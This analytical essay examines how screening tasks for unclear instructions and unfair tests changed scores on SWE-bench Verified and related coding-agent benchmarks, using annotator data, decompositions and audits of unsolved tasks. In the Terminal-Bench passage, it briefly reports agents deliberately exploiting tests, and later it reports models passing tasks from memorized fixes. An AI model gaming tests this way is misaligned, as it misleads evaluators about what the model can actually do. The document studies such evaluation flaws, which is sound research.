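Real annotators don't judge independently, because they will all object to an obviously bad test. If three annotators judged independently and at least one flagged the tests of 61% of tasks, all three would flag the tests of only 2%. Counts from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* put the actual figure at 19%. The second and third annotators therefore removed fewer additional tasks than the example implies. If all three always agreed, a single annotator would have produced the same ratio of 0.32. The true ratio for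 one annotator is probably between 0.32 and 0.68, and the public annotations would allow an exact calculation.

OpenAI's rule for combining ratings matters most for tasks on which annotators disagree. On SWE-bench, they disagreed about the instructions in 35% of tasks and about the tests in 42%, and the rule rejected all of these tasks. If it had required all three annotators to object to the instructions, or all three to object to the tests, the two ratings together would have removed at most 23% of the pool.

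Other benchmark builders have handled disagreement differently. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) had two annotators rate each task separately, then review each other's ratings and agree on one. Fakorede and colleagues also used two annotators, who resolved disagreements by discussion. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to judge the instructions of automatically collected tasks for training agents.

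| Benchmark | Reviewers per task | Handling of disagreement | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 developers | Harshest rating counts | 1,699 | about 539 | 68.3% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 2 annotators | Cross-review to one label | 2,456 | 1,632 | 33.6% |
| MobileDev-Bench | 2 annotators | Discussion | 541 | 407 | 24.8% |
| SWE-rebench V2, instructions only | 3 language models | Any one can reject, according to its builders | 41,349 | 33,049 | 20.1% |

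The pools differ, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the rules. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives counts that allow a closer comparison of SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench. Reviewers unanimously flagged the instructions in about 3.6% of SWE-bench tasks and 3.5% of Multi-SWE-bench tasks, and the tests in about 19% of both. But Multi-SWE-bench's reviewers disagreed about the instructions on only 17% of tasks and about the tests on only 14%. SWE-bench's three reviewers had more chances to disagree than Multi-SWE-bench's two, and OpenAI's rule rejected every task on which they seriously disagreed.

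Fakorede and colleagues rate 32% of the tasks that survived screening in MobileDev-Bench at over an hour, compared with 9% in SWE-bench Verified, and the average fix changes 335 lines in about 13 files. They rejected 84 tasks for unclear instructions and 99 for unsuitable tests, including 55 that failed on both counts. These account for 128 of the 134 tasks they removed. They report difficulty ratings only for the surviving tasks, so we can't tell whether long tasks failed more often. The higher share of long tasks may simply reflect a pool that had more of them to begin with. An earlier filter had also dropped pull requests that touched too many files, so the reviewers never saw the largest changes.

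SWE-rebench V2 seems to describe its clarity filter in two conflicting ways. Badertdinov and colleagues write that they keep a task only if all three models find its instructions adequate, so any one model can reject a task. But when they tested the filter against OpenAI's human labels, a single model caught 22% of the underspecified tasks, while a "consensus" of three models caught 6%. If any one model could reject a task, the three together should catch at least as many as one of them alone, so the 6% makes sense only if all three had to object.

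The number of tasks removed fits the veto better. A filter that caught 6% of underspecified tasks, with 88% of its flags correct as in the test, would have removed less than 3% of SWE-bench, but the actual filter removed 20% of the collected tasks. Differences between the two pools could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. In the example above, the builders' choice of rule changes the relative survival of long tasks from 0.89 to 0.32.

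Catching only 6% doesn't necessarily mean the models judged badly, because the human label they had to match was the harshest of three annotators' labels. A judge that flagged only the 61 tasks on which all three annotators agreed would have caught 9%.

### Whether large, scattered changes also defeat agents

Rejecting large changes more often raises scores only if agents also fail on them more often. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tested this on 45,769 tasks from 1,553 code repositories. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task about five times on average. It solved 67.5% of the tasks at least once.

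Al-Haque and Johnson trained statistical models to predict which tasks were solved, using 54 features of the reference solution, the repository and the wording of the prompt. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | 0.846 |
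| Repository | 0.839 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.599 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The three most informative features were the number of lines the reference solution deletes, the number of separate places it edits, and the average distance between edits in the same file. Higher values of each made failure more likely, so how spread out a change is matters as well as its size. When the edits are far apart, an agent must find every place that needs changing, and missing one can be enough to fail.

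Clear instructions may still matter despite the weak result for prompts. Al-Haque and Johnson measured grammatical features, such as pronouns with several possible referents, and a grammatically simple issue can still omit a fact the agent needs. Wording also mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty, where a prompt feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks.

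The AUC figures may overstate how well size and scatter predict failure on real issues. More than three quarters of the tasks came from SWE-smith, a collection made by automatically inserting bugs into working code, and the rest came from real pull requests. If the inserted bugs were easier for the agent, a statistical model could do well partly by distinguishing the two kinds of task. Al-Haque and Johnson also split their data by task, not by repository, so the model's predictions could draw on how hard other tasks in the same project were. All the attempts came from one agent, which may have particular trouble navigating large repositories.

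Even so, Fakorede and colleagues found a trend in the same direction with four other models. When those models had to find the relevant files themselves, they solved 13% to 16% of tasks that needed changes to one file and none that needed changes to six to ten files.

Neither study separates hard tasks from unfair ones. In these data, an agent fails a task whenever its patch fails the tests, including tests that require an unstated function name or cover an issue the agent never saw. A large, scattered reference solution could predict failure because the work is difficult, or because the tests contain more of the developer's own choices.

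## Whether scores rose because tasks were easier or because impossible ones were gone

In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reports both figures for the model running in Agentless, the best of the scaffolds (software that connects a model to the code) that it tried. Agentless locates the files that probably need changing, has the model write several candidate patches and submits the most common one.

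The model was the same, so the 17-point rise came almost entirely from the change of tasks. As in the invented example of ten tasks, the surviving tasks may have been easier, or the screen may have removed tasks that no agent could pass. The question is how many points came from each cause.

### Splitting the rise

Sort the tasks into difficulty levels. For each level $d$, let $w_d$ be its share of all tasks, $f_d$ the share of its tasks that are feasible, and $s_d$ the agent's solve rate on the feasible ones. If agents never pass an infeasible task, then

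$$\text{Score} = \sum_d w_d \, f_d \, s_d .$$

A screen changes $w_d$ by removing more tasks from some levels than from others, and it raises $f_d$ by removing infeasible tasks. Only $s_d$ depends on the agent's ability, and it does not change as long as the feasible tasks removed from each level are no harder than those kept.

The table below uses the real shares of short and long tasks before and after OpenAI's screen. The other numbers are invented to make the totals match GPT-4o's two scores.

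| Estimated time to fix | Share of tasks, before | Share of tasks, after | Feasible, before | Feasible, after | Solve rate on feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 55% | 100% | 25% |
| Over 1 hour | 22.2% | 9.0% | 40% | 100% | 8% |
| **Score** | | | | | **16.0% before, 33.2% after** |

Changing the shares of short and longer tasks while keeping the infeasible ones raises the score from 16.0% to 20.1%. Making every task feasible then adds the remaining 13.1 points. In the opposite order, making every task feasible raises the score to 27.4%, and changing the shares adds 5.8 points. The split depends on the order because an easier mix raises the score more when more of the tasks can be solved. In this example, the shift towards short tasks accounts for between 4.1 and 5.8 of the 17.2 points,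 or roughly a quarter to a third of the rise.

The table's 100% feasibility figure is too high. OpenAI's 2026 audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks that passed the screen, so at most about 84% were feasible. The screen therefore raised feasibility by less than the table assumes, and GPT-4o's solve rate on the feasible tasks that passed was closer to 40% than 33%.

### OpenAI's test within difficulty levels

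OpenAI's screen had shifted the mix towards easier tasks, so OpenAI tested whether this could explain the higher scores. It grouped the tasks by estimated time to fix and averaged GPT-4o's results over all the scaffolds within each level. Solve rates rose within levels, most clearly in the two levels under an hour, which have the most tasks. A change in the mix alone would have left these rates the same. OpenAI concluded that the rise was consistent with removing impossible tasks from every level rather than removing difficult ones.

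SWE-bench Lite, the subset chosen to be easier, strengthens the argument by serving as a control. Its mix of short and long tasks is close to that of SWE-bench Verified, but its makers did not have three developers check each task for clarity and fair tests, and faults remained. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, classified all 300 Lite tasks by hand and found that 5.0% of the issues proposed a solution different from the developers' own. Another 10.0% lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string, according to the summary in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). OpenAI found that solve rates within each difficulty level appeared unchanged between SWE-bench and Lite. So choosing easier tasks mainly changed the mix of difficulty, while screening for faults also raised solve rates within levels.

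OpenAI's published percentages support its conclusion even without the chart, although OpenAI did not make this calculation. The share of tasks under 15 minutes grew by a factor of 1.58, and the share in every longer level shrank. Whatever an agent's solve rates at each level, this shift can therefore multiply its score by at most 1.58, which would happen only if all its successes were on the shortest tasks. That would take GPT-4o from 16% to about 25%. At least eight points of the rise, nearly four times the standard error of a score on 500 tasks, must have come from higher solve rates within levels. GPT-4o presumably solved some tasks that take longer than 15 minutes, so the shift contributed less than nine points.

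The same calculation is less decisive for SWE-agent, another scaffold. SWE-bench's website lists it at 12.47% on the full benchmark, and *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports 18% on Lite and 22.4% on Verified for SWE-agent with GPT-4. If all three figures come from the same model, the shift between difficulty levels could have raised the Verified score to at most 19.8%, and the remaining 2.6 points could be chance, since the standard error is 1.9 points. More than half of the gain from the full benchmark to Verified also appears on Lite. The samples are small, but easier tasks may have had a larger effect than the GPT-4o figures suggest.

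### How harder tasks could disappear within a level

OpenAI's test rules out selection that moves tasks between levels. But removing the harder feasible tasks within each level would also raise solve rates there, so the chart would look the same.

For example, in the invented table, GPT-4o solves 32.5% of the shortest tasks before the screen, because 65% are feasible and it solves half of those. It would also solve 32.5% if 90% were feasible and it solved about 36% of those. After the screen, it solves 50% in both cases. In the second case, most of the improvement comes from the screen keeping the easier feasible tasks, but the formula would wrongly attribute all of it to removing infeasible tasks.

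This could happen because the levels are broad. A task in the middle level may take an engineer 16 minutes or 59. The survival rate fell with each step up in length, so the quicker tasks within the middle level probably survived more often too.

Time alone, however, is unlikely to have had a large effect within a level. Suppose 40% of the quicker half of the middle level survived and 22% of the slower half, which gives the observed 31%, and that GPT-4o originally solved 20% of the quicker half and 7.5% of the slower half. Selection would then raise its solve rate in that level from 13.75% to about 15.6%, whereas in the invented table it rises to 25%. Selection could explain the rest only if the screen sorted on something that matters much more to an agent than a few dozen minutes of human time.

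The levels may miss some of what makes a task hard for an agent, because they record how long an engineer would need. Al-Haque and Johnson found that scattered edits and large repositories predicted failure, and a fix can be quick for a developer who knows where the edits go but difficult for an agent that has to find them. In their data, the agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none, and only 17.7% on some. When most tasks are either always or never solved, a screen that is even moderately related to difficulty for the agent can change a level's average score a lot. But the 32.5% includes faulty tasks as well as hard ones, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference between tasks is real difficulty.

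The levels barely track how hard the tasks are for recent agents. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 95% on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour and 100% on the 45 longer ones. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 95% on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour and 98% on tasks of one to four hours. Both models score close to 100% and may have seen the tasks in training, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-4o in 2024, whose results probably followed the levels more closely.

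### How often GPT-4o solved the removed tasks

The overall score is an average over the tasks that survived the screen and the tasks it removed, so the two published scores imply a third one. The screen kept 31.7% of the tasks it reviewed and removed 68.3%. If $r$ is GPT-4o's solve rate on the removed tasks, in per cent, then

$$16 = 0.317 \times 33.2 + 0.683 \times r ,$$

which gives $r \approx 8$. OpenAI did not publish this figure. It means that GPT-4o passed roughly one in twelve of the tasks that the screen discarded, or about 90 of the 1,160. Had all of them been impossible, GPT-4o would have needed to score about 50% on the survivors to reach 16% overall.

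The estimate of $r$ is approximate. The 16% covers all 2,294 tasks, while the removal rate comes from the random sample of 1,699 that developers reviewed. The 33.2% covers the 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from roughly 539 survivors, though including the other 39 would barely change the result. Rounding in the 16% could move $r$ by about 0.7 points either way, and the standard error of the 33.2% adds about one point of uncertainty. OpenAI also ran each scaffold only once. A range of 6% to 10% for $r$ seems reasonable. The same equation gives 7.9% for the SWE-agent scores of 12.47% and 22.4%.

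Passing a task doesn't always show that the task was feasible. Of the 112 Verified tasks that SWE-agent passed, Aleithan and colleagues judged 14 of the patches incorrect and 11 incomplete, so about a fifth of the passes were flawed. If that proportion held for GPT-4o on the removed tasks, the 8% would shrink to about 6%. A model can also pass because it has memorized the fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the parameter as part of a later version of Django. GPT-4o may have memorized some fixes as well, but nobody has published a similar check of its passes.

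Even if the 8% figure is accurate, it isn't enough to determine how many of the removed tasks were feasible. It is the product of two unknowns, the feasible share and GPT-4o's solve rate on that share, and very different pairs of values would give the same 8%.

| GPT-4o's solve rate on the feasible removed tasks | Share of removed tasks that were feasible |
|---|---|
| 33%, the same as on the survivors | 24% |
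| 20% | 40% |
| 12% | 67% |
| 8% | 100% |

The top row fits OpenAI's account best. In that row, three quarters of the removed tasks were impossible, and the feasible quarter were no harder than the tasks that were kept. In the lower rows, the screen removed many feasible tasks that were harder than those it kept. The top row's feasible share is almost certainly too low, because the removed tasks were longer on average and GPT-4o should have solved fewer of them even with clear instructions and fair tests. With the invented solve rates from the earlier table, the feasible share is a third.

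OpenAI's description of its filter as probably "overzealous" fits this, as do the annotators' disagreements. For about two thirds of the removed tasks, the annotators did not unanimously agree either that the instructions were inadequate or that the tests were. Some of those who objected will have spotted a real fault that their colleagues missed, so the disputed tasks can't all be counted as sound.

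The public annotations could narrow the range. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published Devin's edits for the 570 SWE-bench tasks it attempted. Matching these edits with the annotations would give Devin's actual solve rate on removed tasks at each time level. It would also show whether Devin did better on tasks that only one annotator rejected than on tasks that all three rejected.

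### Repairing the removed tasks and running them again

Only repairing the removed tasks can fully separate the two explanations. Engineers would add the missing information to the instructions and correct the tests that reject valid work. Other engineers, who had not seen the reference solution, would then do the tasks from the revised instructions to confirm that they were feasible and measure how long they took. Finally, agents would attempt the repaired tasks. If they solved them as often as tasks of the same length that the screen had kept, the screen had removed broken tasks without favouring easy ones. If they solved fewer, the screen had also removed harder tasks.

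The survivors would need the same editing as the rejects. Extra detail can make any task easier, so rewriting only the rejects would make them look too easy. The experiment would need about 250 tasks in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between solve rates of 25% and 15%.

Nobody appears to have done this for the tasks removed from SWE-bench, but several teams have run parts of the experiment elsewhere.

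#### Showing agents the hidden tests

An early version of this experiment gives the agent the tests, which supplies any details missing from the instructions but doesn't fix unreasonable tests. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a run in which Devin could see the tests for 100 tasks from the unscreened benchmark. Devin solved 23% of them, compared with 13.86% of the 570 tasks it had attempted without seeing the tests. One Django task requires an error message whose exact wording isn't in the issue, and Cognition points out that no agent could pass it without seeing the test.

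So Devin still failed 77% of the tasks when it knew what the tests checked. Missing information can't have been the main reason for failure for an agent of early 2024. The nine-point gain is also a high estimate of how much the missing information lowered Devin's score, since an agent that can run the tests can also use them for debugging, as Devin did on another Django task.

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) report that their system, using GPT-5, solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified when it could see the hidden tests and about 68% when it had to write its own. Most of those tasks had adequate instructions, so much of the gain must have come from having good tests. With the older GPT-4.1, the system passed 88.8% of SWE-bench Lite when it could see the tests. An agent that knows the tests can evidently pass most Lite tasks, but this doesn't make them fair to an agent that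 has only the issue.

#### Adding requirements to the instructions

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) compares scores on the same tasks and tests with different instructions. People added written requirements and the names of expected interfaces to the problem statements of its 731 public tasks. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 8.2%. The added information alone roughly tripled the scores, so a gain the size of GPT-4o's doesn't require an easier selection of tasks.

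The comparison probably overstates how much infeasible tasks lowered scores, because some of the additions also gave away part of the solution. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found instructions that walked through the reference solution file by file, and repaired or discarded 22 tasks for giving the answer away. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes more generally that added requirements reduce ambiguity but also change the task. The additions also did not make every task feasible, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were still broken.

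#### Correcting the tests

Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, isolate the effect of the tests more cleanly. They repaired tasks in 13 less common programming languages, and 63 of those tasks kept their original descriptions. For these 63, they graded Claude Opus 5.5's existing patches with both the original and the repaired tests. The pass rate was 29.1% with the original tests and 67.2% with the repaired ones. The patches were the same both times, so neither clearer instructions nor easier tasks can explain the difference.

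A much weaker model, Qwen 3.8 27B, went from 15.2% to 31.0% on the same tasks. Both models' original scores were a little under half of their scores on the repaired tests, which is roughly what the formula predicts when faulty tests multiply every agent's score by the same feasible share. However, the 63 tasks were all in a finished benchmark, and tasks that the team couldn't repair are absent. Opus 5.5 also helped refine some of the tasks, which could have favoured its readings of them.

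The repaired tasks were not especially easy. Opus 5.5 averaged 81.5% over the full benchmark of 202 tasks, so if both results come from the same runs, it solved about 88% of the 139 tasks outside this group. Those 139 tasks had changed descriptions. They may have been easier from the start, or the added text may have made them easier. Editing the survivors as well would remove this ambiguity.

#### Having engineers solve the repaired tasks

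Dan and colleagues came closest to the full experiment when they revised SWE-Bench Pro. One engineer corrected the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then implemented the new version. The team released an edit only if the second engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. Agents had to list installed Mac applications. When an application's name couldn't be read, the hidden test required `Sample` for a folder called `Sample.app`, but the original instructions said to preserve names exactly. Agents kept the `.app`, and every earlier configuration failed. Once the instructions said to remove the ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

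The paper gives results for 27 such repairs. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 (it isn't clear whether that is 15 of the 18 or of the 27). Many of the 18 were apparently ordinary tasks with a sentence missing, though the old scores would have placed them among the benchmark's hardest.

But the engineers discarded tasks with faulty tests instead of rewriting the tests. They removed 89 tasks, mostly because of faults in the tests or the grading setup, so nobody knows how hard those would have been. The agents were also too strong to reveal much about difficulty. The best one solves 99.4% of the revised benchmark, and an agent that solves nearly everything will solve the repaired tasks whether they are hard or easy. A weaker agent, nearer to GPT-4o's level, would show whether the repaired tasks were harder than the rest.

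For SWE-bench, an older model has the further advantage that its training data is less likely to include the published fixes. The people repairing the tasks would also need a rule for when to edit the instructions and when to edit the test. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which prepared tasks for training agents, adds a missing requirement to the issue if it concerns behaviour a user would see. If a test instead requires the developer's particular implementation, it rejects the task, because adding that requirement to the issue would turn fixing a bug into reproducing someone's code. It rejected 17.6% of its candidates for this reason. An experiment on the removed SWE-bench tasks would have to loosen such tests instead, because leaving those tasks out would filter the sample a second time.

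## Hard tasks and broken tasks among those that models fail

Until somebody repairs the tasks that OpenAI's screen removed from SWE-bench, the main evidence about them is that agents rarely pass them. If an agent fails a task 33 times in a row, the task may be infeasible, or it may be feasible but hard, in which case the agent's chance of solving it on any one attempt is probably below 9%. Another hundred failures wouldn't show which explanation is right.

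Low pass rates among rejected tasks therefore can't establish whether a screen is removing hard tasks or defective ones. That takes evidence other than scores, such as whether the reference solution passes, whether the environment worked and what the reviewers objected to. Terminal-Bench 3, a recent version of the benchmark for command-line work, has an unusually full record of such evidence.

### Tasks that reviewers rejected from Terminal-Bench 3

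Contributors write Terminal-Bench tasks and submit them as pull requests. Human reviewers and language models check each task, and agents attempt it, before the maintainers decide whether to merge it. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) analyses a snapshot of the records from this process, covering 1,081 pull requests, 639 scored tasks (those with results from agents) and 28,801 runs. Co-author Ivan Bercovich is also a senior reviewer for the benchmark.

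Most of the runs (21,219, or about 33 per scored task) were ordinary attempts by agents. In another 4,668, the agent was told to pass by any available route, which reveals tests that an agent can cheat. The remaining runs were controls. Of these, 1,605 ran the reference solution to check whether the tests accept it, and 1,309 submitted nothing to check whether the tests reject an empty answer.

The 639 scored tasks include many that were never accepted into Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose first release contains only 74 tasks. The maintainers closed 555 pull requests without merging them, leaving 526 others. If no pull request contained more than one task, at least 113 of the scored tasks came from rejected submissions.

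Lue Chee Lip and colleagues grouped the 555 rejections by main reason and reported the average pass rate on ordinary attempts for several groups.

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Poor quality or metadata | 45% |
| Exploitable tests | 41% |
| Broken or nondeterministic | 18% |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 17% |
| Overfitted tests, or too hard | 10% |

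The largest group of removed tasks was those judged too easy. Their high pass rate is partly circular, because the reviewers could see how agents had done. This screen therefore removed easy tasks as well as hard ones, whereas OpenAI's screen of SWE-bench had no rule against easy tasks.

Agents passed ambiguous tasks about as rarely as broken ones, and a sound but difficult task could easily have a pass rate of 17% too. The bottom row is the least helpful for judging selection bias because it gives a single figure for tasks with overfitted tests, which are defective because they are too strict, and tasks that are only too hard. Nobody can tell from that figure how many sound tasks the reviewers rejected for being hard.

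A builder who inspected only tasks with low pass rates would miss many tasks with exploitable tests. Agents passed tasks with exploitable tests 41% of the time, and some of those passes may have come from exploiting the tests.

Of the rejected submissions, 349 were run. About 42% of these, or nearly 150 tasks, had pass rates of 20% or less, and about 31% had pass rates above 50%. Excluding tasks with clearly defective tests raises the low-scoring share to about 45%, so those tests can't explain most of the low pass rates. The other low pass rates come from some mixture of vague instructions, unreliable environments, overfitted tests that nobody had clearly shown to be defective, and difficult work.

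The labels are rough because a single language model read each review discussion once and assigned one main reason, even where a task had several faults. A hard task with a vague instruction would be labeled ambiguous, and the label would not show that it was also hard. The attempts also came from various models and scaffolds in no fixed combination, so the difference between a 17% pass rate for one group and 10% for another may partly reflect which agents tried which tasks.

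### The 125 tasks that no agent solved

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues then examined the 125 scored tasks that no agent had passed in an ordinary attempt. They applied checks in a fixed order and assigned each task to the first category that fit.

| Category | What put a task there | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failing reference solution | The author's own solution did not pass | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults | At least half of the agents' failures came from the infrastructure | 8 |
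| Passable only by exploit | There was firm evidence that an agent could defeat the tests without doing the work | 4 |
| Credible | The reference solution passed every time anyone ran it | 78 |
| Undetermined | None of the above applied | 21 |

The task iron-codex is a credible example of a hard task. Agents failed it in all 33 trials, although its reference solution passes and infrastructure faults did not cause most of the failures. Agents also scored 0% on pipeline-tied-weights, but all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work, so that score, unlike the one for iron-codex, is not evidence of what agents can do.

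The typical failed attempt at iron-codex produced about 275,000 tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), so the agents evidently worked on the task. But long output is only weak evidence that a task is hard rather than broken. Dan and colleagues compared solved and failed runs by three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical solved one. Agents that can't find an answer keep going, and presumably do so whether or not the task has one.

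The 78 credible tasks make up 62% of the 125, but that figure overestimates how many were both hard and fair. None of the checks covers underspecified instructions or tests that reject other valid solutions. The scikit-learn task with the exact warning message would pass them all, because its reference solution works and an empty answer fails. If no agent had guessed the wording, it would count as credible. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge that their label does not prove that the tests accept every valid solution. They also caution that agents may have failed a credible task while installing software or resolving dependencies, before reaching the part meant to be difficult.

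The evidence for the 78 is also weak. For 53 of them, the record contains only one run of the reference solution, and an unreliable test can pass once by luck. Requiring at least two runs leaves only 25 tasks. The 21 undetermined tasks, however, may include sound ones for which nobody recorded a successful reference run. The record does show a fault of some kind in 26 of the 125 tasks, or 21%.

Language models made some of the judgements used to sort the tasks. On 53 disputed runs, a panel of model judges was unanimous 48 times, but its majority matched the hand-assigned labels only 41 times. Moving the threshold for infrastructure faults changed the category of only one to three tasks.

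For tasks that agents sometimes solve, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues tried measuring difficulty by the number of output tokens in the shortest successful run, which doesn't depend directly on the pass rate. They left out tasks with suspect tests and compared 217 tasks that agents rarely passed with 129 that agents passed more often. The median was 24,829 tokens for the first group and 12,388 for the second. A randomly chosen task from the first group had a higher token count than a randomly chosen task from the second 75% of the time.

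This suggests that the low pass rates in that group partly reflect how much work the tasks take, since a quick task that agents fail because it doesn't state a file name should have a short successful run whenever an agent guesses the name. But the shortest of two successful runs will usually be longer than the shortest of twenty, even if the tasks are identical, so rarely passed tasks would appear to take more work anyway. The paper does not report a correction for this. The measure can't be calculated for the 125 unsolved tasks because they have no successful runs.

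About a quarter of the 74 released tasks still needed fixing after an elaborate review. In the next version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers fixed unreliable behaviour or misspecification in 19 tasks, after user reports and their own leaderboard runs. They removed another eight, two of them for unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

### Looking for faults after the results are in

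Many benchmark builders now wait until strong agents have attempted the tasks, then inspect the ones that remain unsolved. This saves labour and catches faults that earlier reviewers missed. One example is CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The best agents scored around 20% when it came out. According to its builders' December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the faults in grading were much less apparent at release. Agents only later solved tasks by correct methods that the builders hadn't expected.

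There is a simple reason why faults seem to multiply as agents improve. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that no agent can pass, and $s$ the share of the other tasks that a given agent solves. Then

$$\text{Faulty share of failures} = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-s)} .$$

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and therefore impossible. An agent that solves 20% of the rest will fail 82 tasks out of 100, and only 10 of those 82 (12%) are faulty. On the same benchmark, an agent that solves 90% of the rest will fail 19, and 10 of those (53%) are faulty. You'd therefore expect a high rate of faults among a strong agent's failures even on a mostly sound benchmark, and that rate doesn't mean that hard tasks are usually broken.

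In June 2025, Brand and Denain made an early estimate of how many SWE-bench Verified tasks are invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the figure rises to 10%. They concluded that the true figure was between 5% and 10%.

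They were deliberately strict because they wanted an upper bound. In one task, the issue mentions a failure with negative hours, and the tests also check negative minutes. They counted the task as invalid, although many programmers would have thought to handle both. If the 40 were a random selection, sampling error means the invalid share of the 85 could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 46%. That would be 4% to 8% of the benchmark, before extending the estimate to partly solved tasks.

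OpenAI found a much higher rate in February 2026. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every reported fault.

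The audit found material faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the instructions never gave, such as the pylint function name. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description, as in the SymPy task drawn from a pull request that fixed three issues. The remaining seven had other problems. All of these tasks had passed the 2024 screen, in which one annotator's objection was enough to reject a task. A screen can evidently reject many sound tasks and still let faulty ones through.

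If no agent could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was less than three points below that, which would explain much of the slowdown.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 10% that was supposed to be a strict upper figure. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks, which probably included nearly all of the 85 that Brand and Denain had found unsolved. If so, the larger number of tasks reviewed can't fully explain the difference. At Brand and Denain's rate, about 30 of the 85 would be faulty, so 52 of the other 53 would have to be faulty too. That is implausible, because some leading system had solved each of those other tasks. More probably, OpenAI's six engineers per task and a second team found faults that Brand and Denain had missed, or the two groups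 used different standards for calling a task faulty.

OpenAI had no comparison group. To know how unusual a fault rate of 59.4% is, you'd want the same engineers to also review some of the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. They shouldn't know which tasks o3 had failed, because knowing that a strong model kept failing a task gives them a reason to suspect the task. A comparison group would also improve the estimate for the whole benchmark. If even one in ten of the 362 had a material fault, the overall rate would be about 24% instead of 16%.

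### Solved tasks that were still unfair

Agents' successes seem to offer a check on such audits, because a task that some agent has passed should be solvable. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues treat an ordinary pass as evidence of at least one feasible route. Dan and colleagues write that each of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 was solved by at least one leading model, and they take this as independent confirmation that every task is solvable.

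There is reason to doubt this inference. GPT-5.2 solved the 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, but it drew on its memory of Django for at least one of them, the `edit_only` task.

OpenAI then tested how widely models had memorized the benchmark. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django login function from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, returned details of its description and fix, including a corrected pattern for checking usernames.

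The questioner had access to the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a second model to look for leaks and had people read the strongest cases. The examples prove that models from three companies had been trained on at least some of the fixes. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks were affected, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned may not have relied on it while working on the task. But a memorized fix can supply the details that an underspecified task leaves out, and OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had been trained on.

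Memory isn't the only way to pass an unfair task. A model may simply guess what the tests want. OpenAI concedes that some models might think to create a function with the name that the pylint tests import. And with enough attempts, a lucky guess becomes likely. If an agent has a 5% chance of hitting on an unstated name, the chance that it passes at least once in 64 runs is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\% .$$

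A rule that accepts every task with at least one pass would approve this one almost every time.

A third possibility is that OpenAI's engineers were wrong about some of the 31 tasks and the model worked them out from the code. A pass shows that the task was fair only if this explanation is correct. Distinguishing the three explanations requires reading the model's reasoning or testing a model that has not seen the fix.

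The same doubt now applies to very high scores. A model that scores 95% on SWE-bench Verified fails 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. Recent models are close to that level on the parts of the benchmark that Vals AI reports separately. Either those models have information about what the hidden tests require, or many of the 82 tasks were fairer than OpenAI believed.

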